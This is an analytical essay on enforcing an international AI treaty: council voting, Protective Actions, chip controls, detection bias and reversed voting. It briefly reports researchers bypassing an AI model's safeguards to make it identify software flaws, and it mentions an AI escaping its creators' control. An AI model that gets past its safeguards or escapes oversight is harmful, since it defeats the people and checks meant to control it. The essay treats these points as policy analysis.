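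The voting rule for these inspections is weaker than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it takes three quarters of the council to stop an inspection and the accused state has no vote. In the book's treaty, a majority must vote for the inspection, and no clause bars the accused state from voting. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but a government that wanted to delay could probably find a reason to object to the list.

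The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory, unless the council changes the number. The same limit protects large countries more than small ones. If other governments suspected 200 buildings in a large country and ten in a small one, inspectors could visit every suspected building in the small country twice within a year, but only a tenth of those in the large one.

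Once the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The draft uses that term for sabotage, seizure or military force against prohibited AI development. The hardware penalty does more than restore the earlier situation, because the violator loses chips it could have kept using lawfully. It is also one of the few penalties in these treaties that would directly reduce a state's ability to repeat the violation.

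The withdrawal clause seems to be a response to North Korea's exit from the NPT. Nothing in the NPT makes a departing member return the equipment it acquired. The book's treaty requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that time, the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the agency's supervision. Protective Actions remain possible after it leaves. This is a serious obstacle for a state with two or three clusters, but a nuclear power with hundreds of data centres could announce its withdrawal and keep the chips. The other parties would then have the same options as if it had stayed in the treaty and cheated.

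### Protective Actions

Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty allows any party to take a Protective Action if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The party doesn't need a prior finding or vote, and the target may be a country that never joined. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time is short, the party should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action as a pretext for annexing territory or changing the regime.

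The condition about superintelligence restricts less than it seems to, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A hospital group that trained a diagnostic model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP without an exemption would in principle qualify as a target, protected only by the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

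The drafters skip the vote to save time. They think that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everybody, so a state that waits for a council to decide may wait too long. Baruch made nearly the same argument against the veto in 1946, but he wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance. Article XII instead leaves the first judgement about evidence and force to whichever state decides to act.

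All parties, including the target of a Protective Action, agree not to treat "measured" actions as provocations or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The council reviews each action, and if it considers one unnecessary or badly aimed, it can impose the same penalties on the attacker as on any other violator. This is an improvement on the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto criticism of its own attacks. But the review takes place only after the attack, and an attacker with a permanent seat may vote in it.

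The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attack, and a training run is not one on any ordinary reading. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. One could argue that states joining the AI treaty consent in advance to strikes on their own data centres, but lawyers would dispute how far such consent can go, and the argument does not apply to states that haven't joined.

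### A council of two

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same training thresholds, the limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities and the idea of Protective Actions. The main change is who governs. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The coalition is meant to include as many countries as possible, but joining does not bring a seat on the council.

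Scher and colleagues say that this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so no agreement can work without both. A small council can also change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect that the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join. Because neither trusts the other, the agreement supports each government's own intelligence gathering as well as joint monitoring.

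Scher and colleagues propose that enforcement begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these fail, countries could disrupt or slow the forbidden work by other means. The proposal's nonproliferation measures, such as export controls on chips, are aimed mainly at states outside the agreement, but it also names secret government projects inside member states as one of the two main threats to the agreement. The penalties seem to suit outsiders better, since sanctions and chip embargoes work well against a small importer but much less well against the country that designs the chips or the one building its own supply.

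A possible answer is that the two founders would not need much deterring. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. If a government expected a superintelligence to kill its own citizens, its gain G from building one would be negative. This is a good argument for a government that is certain of that outcome, but Scher and colleagues rest much of their case on a risk of extinction of about 10 per cent. A government that believed this number might still be tempted to build a superintelligence because of the 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, especially if it suspected its rival of cheating. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

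### One violation under both drafts

Suppose two parties each conduct a secret training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit, on 2,000 hidden H100 chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, a realistic figure for large runs, each run would take about 29 days. One party is a permanent member of the Security Council, and the other is a small state without nuclear weapons or a seat on either council. In the table, the permanent member is treated as one of the two founders of the November agreement.

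| | Book's treaty, permanent member | Book's treaty, small state | November agreement, founder | November agreement, small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes the accused holds | 1 of 15 | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Votes needed for a finding | 8 of the other 14 | 8 of 15 | Its own as well as its rival's | Both founders' |
| Main penalty | An order to give up chips, which it can refuse | The same order, with force in reserve | Whatever the rival can impose | Sanctions, then disruption |
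| Who could use force | Another nuclear power, at the risk of war | Several military powers | The rival, at the risk of war | Either founder |

Under the book's treaty, another party that noticed the site's electricity use in the first week could wait five days for an explanation, win a vote and still get inspectors inside before the run was half finished. But with 20,000 chips, the same run would take about three days, less than the five days the accused party has to explain itself. A country with a large AI industry can divert 20,000 chips far more easily than a small state can smuggle them in.

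A permanent member always sits on the council, so it can always vote in its own case. If the treaty had as many parties as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 188 others would share the ten elected seats, and a typical small state would have a vote in its own case about one time in nineteen. That single vote has a modest effect. Under the stricter rule of eight votes, if each member other than the accused has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a finding, independently of the rest, the council finds against a small state without a seat 79 per cent of the time and against a permanent member 69 per cent of the time.

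Pressure on the other members makes a much bigger difference. If some of them depend on the permanent member for trade or protection, and each becomes only 40 per cent likely to support a finding against it, the chance of such a finding drops to 15 per cent. Real votes are not independent, since allies vote together, but the comparison shows why removing the veto alone would not make findings symmetric.

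After a finding, the council orders both states to give up the 2,000 chips. The agency has inspectors but no soldiers, so it can collect the chips only if the state cooperates. The small state has good reason to cooperate, because other parties could cut off its chip supply and eventually bomb the building, but the permanent member can refuse. The treaty gives every party the same right to take Protective Action, so Fiji could lawfully sabotage an American data centre, but only a few governments have the means. The governments most likely to succeed have nuclear weapons and would be attacking another nuclear-armed country. A cyberattack would be less dangerous than a missile, but the attacker would have to publish a statement about it as soon as security permits, and could hardly count on a nuclear power to keep its promise not to retaliate.

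Suppose the parties carry out a penalty nine times in ten against the small state and one time in ten against the permanent member. The small state's expected penalty, with the earlier values of p = 0.8 and S = 100, is 0.8 × 0.79 × 0.9 × 100, or about 57. The permanent member's is 0.8 × 0.69 × 0.1 × 100, or about 5.5, even without any pressure on the other voters. If both would gain 30 from the run, the treaty deters only the small state.

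An innocent small state is also in more danger, because a powerful government can lawfully attack without the council's approval if it believes its own intelligence. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, over weapons that no longer existed. If the council later called the attack unnecessary and ordered the attacker to give up some of its own hardware, it would have to enforce that order against a permanent member, with the difficulties already described.

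Under the November agreement, if China accuses the United States and the council divides one to one, there is no majority for a finding. Each founder can therefore block a finding against itself, as it could in the Security Council, unless the accused has to abstain or a tie counts against it. The accuser is left with the remedies that the superpowers had under the ABM and INF treaties. It can threaten to resume its own training, which will work if the violator still wants the agreement. A founder that believes it is ahead may be glad to be released from the agreement, though its rival would then be racing too.

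The small state has no vote, and the two founders can agree on sanctions quickly. Whether they do will depend partly on whether the state is a close partner of either founder. If it is, that founder can protect it, much as China long protected North Korea, and a majority of other countries cannot override the refusal, whereas a majority at the OPCW did so over Syria. If it has no such partner, it has fewer chances to defend itself than under the book's treaty, where it could seek the support of seven more council members besides the one that doubted the evidence.

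Britain, France and Russia would lose the most by moving from the book's treaty to the November agreement. They have permanent seats under the treaty but would start with none under the agreement, so its founders could find any of them in violation without that country's consent. Russia could then face American and Chinese sanctions it could not vote against, but its nuclear weapons would still make a strike on a Russian data centre about as dangerous as a strike on an American one.

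## How an AI treaty could punish weaker states more than powerful ones

A government that controls something other countries need can penalise them without winning a vote. In AI, that is mainly computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws partly on customs records, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries combined. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They rent out much of it as cloud services.

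Production is even more concentrated. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). MIRI says that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

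Small countries therefore hold some of this leverage, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are unlikely to cut off the United States. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, and the Netherlands is an American ally. China can retaliate more strongly by withholding rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were still negotiating over American concerns about shortages, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported.

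A chip embargo works slowly, because the chips a country already owns keep running. Worldwide AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If that growth continued and a country could buy no new chips, its share of the world total would fall to 30 per cent of its starting level after one year and 9 per cent after two.

Large buyers can also partly evade embargoes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The 2,000 chips in the earlier example of a secret training run are 0.3 per cent of that middle estimate. A small country without China's money and trading networks would find an embargo much harder to evade.

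Suppliers can cut off rented computing power much faster. In April 2026, American rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, according to Epoch AI. In November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict this too, The Straits Times reported.

### The order to cut off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, received a letter from the American government ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos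 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 by then, while foreign users had to wait until 1 July for Fable 5.

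The order did not punish a treaty violation, and American customers lost access too. But a treaty party with the same power could cut off an accused country within hours, without a finding of a violation or published evidence. A government whose tax office or hospitals relied on one American model would suffer much more than one that could switch to a Chinese model.

### Unequal detection

Suppose a weak state and a strong state each commit 100 violations. Others detect 80 per cent of the weak state's violations and penalise 90 per cent of those. They detect 20 per cent of the strong state's violations and penalise 5 per cent of those. As before, the violator loses 100 from each penalty.

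| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 | 20 |
| Penalised | 72 | 1 |
| Expected penalty for each violation | 72 | 1 |

The weak state's expected penalty is 72 times the strong state's, because it is 4 times as likely to be detected and its expected penalty once detected is 18 times as large. Equal detection alone would raise the strong state's expected penalty from 1 to 4, and equal treatment after detection alone would raise it to 18. Both are below the gain of 30 in the earlier examples, but the two reforms together would raise the penalty to 72.

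A strong state may be harder to catch because it has more places to hide a violation. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. A cluster of 2,000 H100s, which uses roughly 3 megawatts including cooling, would attract little attention there but would stand out in a country with three data centres. MIRI also notes that smaller countries have less intelligence infrastructure of their own.

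Powerful states may sometimes find it harder to hide violations than weak ones. American AI companies employ thousands of people who could talk to journalists, and the United States and China have strong reasons to watch each other. North Korea would probably be harder to inspect than either. But even if the detection rates in the example were reversed, the weak state's expected penalty would still be higher, at 18 compared with 4 for the strong state.

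### Limits that preserve a lead

A treaty's cutoff date can also favour some states. The NPT reserved nuclear-weapon status for countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. A cap on AI training could have a similar effect if it let states keep using models they had already trained, because countries without powerful models could not lawfully catch up.

Limits on hardware raise the same problem. If every country halved its computing power, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China. An equal ceiling would require the largest cut from the United States, which would probably resist it. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, and Japan resented its share and eventually left the treaty.

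States that are behind would also have more reason to break the limits, so more of the penalties could fall on them even if the inspectors were impartial. The leading states might also control later changes to the rules. MIRI's proposed agreement lets a technical body tighten the training threshold immediately, for 30 days, unless the council objects. This makes sense, because better methods may make smaller training runs dangerous. But only the United States and China would have votes on that council at first.

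A leader that stops also gives up the further advantage it expected to gain. A joint freeze would indefinitely preserve the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, which gives Washington a good reason to accept it and Beijing a good reason to ask for something in return.

### Violations that finish before a council can act

The Soviet Union could undo its violation of the ABM Treaty by demolishing a radar, but a trained AI model is a set of files that somebody can copy and hide. If inspectors remove the chips after the training run, the next run will be harder, but the violator may still have the model.

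A state with more chips can also finish a violation sooner. In the earlier example, a council that needed three weeks to act could still stop the 29-day run on 2,000 chips if somebody noticed it early, but the three-day run on 20,000 chips would end before the council could act.

For superintelligence, the delay might make any penalty impossible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with that advantage could ignore a council's orders. The paper also points out that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own. A council would then have more time to act.

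Governments that fear acting too late are more likely to act on suspicion, which is much safer against a weak country. MIRI expects other states to sabotage a secret superintelligence project if they learn of it. But states that have their own computing hardware and doubt they can stop the project may abandon the agreement and join the race. Governments would therefore be more likely to sabotage a small state's project and to compete with a great power's.

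### AI systems as monitors and judges

AI systems could help enforce a treaty by preventing or detecting violations. For prevention, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's instruction to arrange a training run that the treaty forbids.

A common problem in arms control is that inspections intrusive enough to be convincing may also expose secrets. If other governments could verify that a state's AI agents were built to obey the treaty, they would have less need to read the instructions it gave them. *Treaty-Following AI* calls a commitment to use such agents "self-executing", because nobody has to punish a violation that the agent refuses to carry out. Agents that refused nine in ten forbidden orders would prevent most violations, even by a state too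 powerful to penalise.

But the official could give the same order to human engineers, or to an agent without the restriction. Other governments would need to know which agents a state was using and how it had trained them, so some of the intrusive inspection would still be needed. States that build their own agents could replace or retrain them, while a small country that rented agents from an American company would be bound by the company's restrictions. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later work, although companies carry out most of the largest training runs.

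Agents would also have to interpret unclear rules. For example, agents trained in Washington and Moscow might have read the ABM Treaty's "periphery" rule for radars differently. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or writing special rules and creating arbitrators or courts for each treaty. It would also treat an agent's acts as legally the acts of the state that deployed it, so a government could not blame its software for a violation.

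A treaty agency could also use AI to detect violations by searching satellite images, electricity records and customs data for hidden clusters. It would probably have to get its most capable models from an American or Chinese company. If an agency with international staff had relied on Fable 5 in June 2026, the American order would have shut down its monitoring for nearly three weeks.

The data could also cause new decisions to repeat old inequalities. In the example of unequal detection, the two states cheated equally often, but inspectors recorded 80 violations by the weak state and 20 by the strong one. A model trained on those records would predict that the weak state was four times as likely to cheat. If the agency then sent more inspectors to the weak state, it would find more violations there, which would seem to confirm the prediction.

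A fairly accurate detection system could still produce many false accusations. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 sites, of which ten hide a violation. If its system detects 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent sites, it will flag eight guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones. Only about one flagged site in seven would be guilty, so the flags would be a reasonable basis for choosing which sites to inspect but a very poor one for imposing penalties.

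To contest a finding, an accused state would need to see the evidence, test the model and present its own data. Anthropic could challenge the accusation against Fable 5 because it had access to the report and employed specialists who could examine it and repeat the test on other models. A small government without such specialists might be unable to answer a mistaken finding, especially if the evidence came from another country's secret intelligence.

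Automatic findings could still reduce favouritism. A fixed rule would have treated Romania's and South Korea's undeclared plutonium alike, provided the same evidence had been entered for both. But somebody would have to choose the rule. A threshold of one gram of plutonium would have excluded both cases, while having no threshold would have meant reporting both. Other states can see that choice and object to it if the agency publishes its rule in advance. But if the rule is part of a model that nobody outside the agency can examine, the agency has just as much discretion as before, and its use of that discretion is harder to challenge.

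A finding would also do nothing by itself to make states impose a penalty. In the earlier example, where each of three steps has a 37 per cent chance, making the finding certain would raise the expected penalty from about 4 to 11, still well below the gain of 30.

### Reciprocity between the United States and China

This inequality may matter less if the two leading AI powers can restrain each other. Each could respond to a violation by resuming its own training, without a council's permission. The Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar under similar pressure. The United States and China also have the intelligence services to monitor each other, and an uncontrolled AI system could harm both.

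The threat of a renewed race works best between near equals, and it is unclear how equal the United States and China are. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power. Suppose China would lose 60 and gain 20 from such a race, while the United States would lose 20 and gain 60. By the earlier formula for withdrawal, S = L − F, ending the treaty would penalize China by 40 and benefit the United States by 40.

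Those figures may exaggerate the difference, since a lead in chips need not produce an equally large lead in models. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If American leaders believe that too, they have more to fear from a renewed race. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

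The planned channel for AI incidents could provide early evidence of whether reciprocity would work between the United States and China. It would look more promising if each government reported embarrassing accidents by its own companies and corrected them when the other complained. The best evidence would be an American concession under Chinese pressure, because the United States has the stronger position. Even then, reciprocity would protect only the two powers from each other, and a small state could not make a comparable threat against either.

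### When states fear their own AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that states may need little punishment to keep to a treaty, because a race to superintelligence would endanger the winner too. They start from two assumptions made by those who favour a race, that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also destroy its creator if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give the people in charge enough power to threaten democracy at home.

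They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 4, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. If x is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is better when

10x > 4x + 2(1 − x)

This is true whenever x is above 0.25. The state needs reasonable assurance about its rival, which verification can provide, but it does not need the threat of a penalty.

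The result changes if the state is confident it can control the system. If racing alone is worth 15, the state does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will not. Only an expected penalty of more than 5 would then stop it, and powerful states are the least likely to face one. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also much weaker for violations that fall short of superintelligence. A state might break the limits to train a better system for cyberattacks without expecting to lose control of it.

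Leaders' decisions would be the best evidence of whether fear of losing control of AI would restrain governments. If a government stopped a valuable project without foreign pressure because its tests showed that risk, fear would deserve more weight as a reason for restraint. If it continued, or accepted the risk because it distrusted a rival, the treaty would need penalties as well as verification.

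### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI argues that an agreement can work even if some countries don't join, as long as its members control the supply of advanced chips. Members would gather their chips in monitored clusters, refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to nonmembers, and stop nonmembers from using the clusters remotely. Nonmembers would have less hardware as their old chips wore out. Members would also forbid their citizens to help banned projects abroad, which should make it harder for researchers to move to a country without limits.

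Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would receive technical help. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. If they pursued superintelligence, they would also face sanctions and then Protective Actions. A poor country might reasonably accept these terms, especially if it had no prospect of building advanced AI.

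The best case for an unequal treaty is probably that it could prevent dangerous projects in most of the world. But it would do much less to stop projects in the United States or China, which would run the coalition. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, though, and MIRI's view of superintelligence implies that even one comparable failure would be unacceptable.

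Whether controlling chips is enough depends partly on how fast AI methods improve. MIRI accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years. It could happen sooner if researchers keep finding ways to train dangerous models on far fewer chips. Chip controls also depend on preventing smuggling. According to Epoch AI, trade records show $3.8 billion of servers entering China from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. If suppliers cannot close gaps like this, they will struggle to keep chips from a determined buyer.

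### Differences between AI and nuclear weapons

The nuclear record may be a poor guide to AI. Companies build most advanced AI, and businesses use the same chips for ordinary work, while a bomb has no civilian use. Katzke and Futerman raise the possibility that, for systems short of superintelligence, a country may gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from building the most advanced model. An AI treaty might then have no single forbidden act as clear as a nuclear test. It also need not copy the NPT's two classes of members.

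An AI treaty could be easier to enforce against a powerful country when private companies develop the AI, because a government can give orders to a company much more easily than a treaty body can give orders to a government. Anthropic complied with the American order on the day it arrived. If a treaty led countries to pass strict domestic laws, courts might stop an American company even though no foreign state could penalise the United States. Domestic laws would help much less if the government itself ran the secret project.

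Powerful states have escaped penalties mainly because they can block decisions, refuse inspectors, threaten retaliation and make sanctions expensive for others. These advantages do not depend on nuclear technology. Russia and Syria, for example, faced unequal penalties over chemical weapons under a treaty that gave them the same duties. Past arms control treaties are therefore fairly strong evidence of what would happen after a state was caught breaking an AI treaty. They are weaker evidence of whether it would be caught, because chips and training runs differ so much from uranium and missiles.

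The most direct test of whether an AI treaty punishes weaker states more would be to compare how states respond when countries of unequal power break the same rule in the same way. If a great power and a small state exceeded a training limit by similar amounts and faced comparable losses, the record of older arms control treaties would deserve less weight.

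## Voting and legal rules that would treat violators alike

A treaty can settle whether an accused state votes in its own case, who examines the evidence and what happens when members disagree, though no voting rule can make weak states as powerful as strong ones. Governments have tried most of the options in trade, finance and arms control, so there is some evidence of how powerful states behave under them.

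### Keeping the accused out of the vote

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member that obeyed the rule would therefore lose only the power to block milder steps, such as an investigation.

According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), only six Council members have ever abstained because of the rule. France and Britain did so in 1946, in a dispute with Syria and Lebanon. The last was Argentina in June 1960, after Israeli agents had seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on its territory. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft fell under Chapter VI because it called for a peaceful resolution of "this dispute". However, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea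 in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) notes that no member told Russia to abstain. Two years later, Ukraine complained that states "blatantly ignored" the rule.

Nobody is responsible for applying the obligatory abstention rule. Security Council members have generally avoided asking the Council's president to rule on whether a dispute exists, and Britain is the only permanent member to have raised the matter, in 1947. The others have little reason to set a precedent that could later deprive them of a vote. Legal scholars still hope to revive the rule. Trahan (2023), in *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly*, urged states to use it more after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, revisited how it should be interpreted.

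The permanent members of the UN Security Council are unlikely to accept exclusion from votes on penalties in their own cases. In October 2026 Anna Evstigneeva, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, objected to calling the veto a defect and described it as a safeguard against new global threats, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention considered asking the permanent members to waive the veto at least for investigations, but did not adopt the idea. The five did accept exclusion under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where neither the accuser nor the accused votes on stopping a challenge inspection, but that rule does not extend to sanctions.

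The League of Nations penalised a great power without counting its vote when it expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland. The Soviet army fought on, and Finland gave up territory the following March.

A rule that bars only the accused state from voting would still let its allies vote. Russia was not the state accused of dropping sarin in Syria, so such a rule would not have stopped its vetoes. A broader rule could also exclude close allies, but members would then argue about which states count as close allies.

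The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty lets an accused government vote, and changing the voting procedures later would require every party's consent. A rule barring the accused from voting would therefore have to be in the treaty from the start, because any government that expected the rule to hurt it could block the amendment.

### When disagreement lets a penalty stand

Suppose a 15-member council needs eight votes to impose a penalty. The accused and five friends oppose it, six members support it and three abstain, so it fails, two votes short. If the penalty instead took effect unless eight members voted to stop it, the same votes would let it stand, because only six members oppose it.

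| Voting rule | Accused votes | Accused excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Eight votes needed to impose the penalty | 6 in favour, so it fails | 6 in favour, so it fails |
| Eight votes needed to stop the penalty | 6 against, so it stands | 5 against, so it stands |
| More votes for than against | 6 to 6, so it fails | 6 to 5, so it passes |

Barring the accused from voting changes the result here only if the council compares votes for with votes against. If a penalty needs eight votes in favor, removing an opponent doesn't bring it closer to eight. Under the reversed rule, where eight votes stop a penalty, barring the accused would matter if it would have cast the eighth vote.

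Reversed voting makes it harder to protect a violator but much easier to penalise an innocent state. Suppose the evidence is weak, and each of the other 14 members independently has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a penalty, a 40 per cent chance of opposing it and a 40 per cent chance of abstaining. A penalty that needs eight supporters would pass about 0.2 per cent of the time, while one that stands unless eight members oppose it would stand 85 per cent of the time. A council should therefore reverse the vote only after someone reliable has examined the evidence.

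At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel, usually of three independent experts, first decides whether a member has broken the trade rules. Its ruling takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it, so the winner alone can prevent a rejection. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, normally with tariffs, and members can again refuse only by unanimous agreement. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the value of the trade the winner is losing because of the violation.

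The United States accepted this system and has sometimes complied with its rulings. In 2003 it lifted its steel tariffs within a month of losing an appeal, while the European Union was preparing to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Antigua and Barbuda also won a case, over American restrictions on its online casinos. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by suspending American copyrights and similar rights worth $21 million a year. The United States kept its restrictions because that amount was too small to matter to it. Both rulings were equally binding, but the European Union could threaten much larger economic losses than Antigua and Barbuda could.

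The system also depended on appointments that any one government could block. The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal, and every government had to agree to each new member. The United States accused the body of exceeding its powers and missing its deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all appointments. The body now has no members, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The European Union, China and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

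Disputes over appointments also kept the panel of experts on Iran sanctions idle for a year, according to Arab News' *Pakistan abstains as Russia, China veto UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*. The National reported that the American delegate said panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic had run into difficulties too.

An AI treaty could keep judges in office until their successors take over, or let an outside official fill any seat that stays empty for 30 days. It could also let a ruling stand when nobody is available to hear the appeal.

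The European Union has tried reversed voting on members that breach its limits on government deficits. In 2003 France and Germany both exceeded the limit. Neither could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and the finance ministers declined to take the next step towards penalties against either. Under a rule adopted in 2011, a fine that the European Commission recommends for a country that uses the euro takes effect unless a weighted majority of governments rejects it within ten days.

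Reversed voting moved the decision on fines from the governments to the Commission, which starts the procedure and has been reluctant to recommend them. In 2016 the Commission proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it was lenient towards French deficits "because it is France". An AI treaty could avoid this problem by letting any party start the procedure and by requiring the agency to start it when the evidence reaches a set standard.

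Great powers would probably accept reversed voting only for limited penalties. At the WTO, a member can lose at most roughly the trade it has taken from others. The Security Council's permanent members accepted snapback because it applied to Iran and not to them.

### Findings first, penalties by a fixed scale

Under the book's treaty, the agency's technical staff may compile documents and recommend measures, but the Executive Council decides both whether a state has broken the treaty and what to do about it. A government that wants to spare an ally from sanctions can therefore vote that there was no violation. If an independent panel ruled on violations instead, that government would have to defend its leniency openly.

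In October 1904 a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The dispute might have led to war, but the two governments gave the inquiry to five admirals, from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria-Hungary. The admirals found no justification for the attack. They had no power to impose a penalty, but both governments accepted their finding, and Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation. A similar inquiry might suit an accident involving AI agents, where both governments want to know what happened and neither wants to escalate.

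Revill and colleagues consider a reputation for impartiality essential, but it is hard to maintain if the head of the inspectorate can lose the job over an unwelcome report. The book's treaty lets two thirds of the council recall the director-general and lists no grounds for doing so. A single long term, with removal only after a court has established misconduct, would better protect the director-general.

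According to Dorn and Scott, the United States opposed votes on compliance under the Chemical Weapons Convention and also proposed that members should not vote on the reports of fact-finding inquiries. An AI treaty could usefully copy the rule on reports, because no majority could then reject inconvenient facts.

A separate finding achieves little if the council can still choose to do nothing. Dorn and Scott argue that penalties should be proportionate, the same for everyone, and imposed as soon as a body has determined non-compliance. The book's treaty does not tie specific violations to specific responses, so the council could answer the same secret training run with extra monitoring for a permanent member and confiscation for a small state.

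A fixed scale of penalties would prevent unequal treatment. Reporting a lawful run late might bring extra monitoring, for example, and hiding a cluster might mean surrendering its chips. Baruch also wanted penalties fixed in advance. Major powers have usually preferred to decide case by case, with some reason, because a rigid scale would have treated Albania's broken incinerator like deliberate defiance. Members may also refuse to find a violation if they think the listed penalty is too harsh. A better scale would set a range for each violation and require published reasons for going outside it.

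Deadlines keep a council from protecting a violator by delaying its decision. The book's treaty gives the accused five days to explain itself but sets no deadline for the council to decide. It does set one for reviewing planned training runs. A run is approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond to the report of it within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period. The drafters could handle suspected violations the same way, by requiring a cluster to stop training on the sixth day unless inspectors accepted the explanation.

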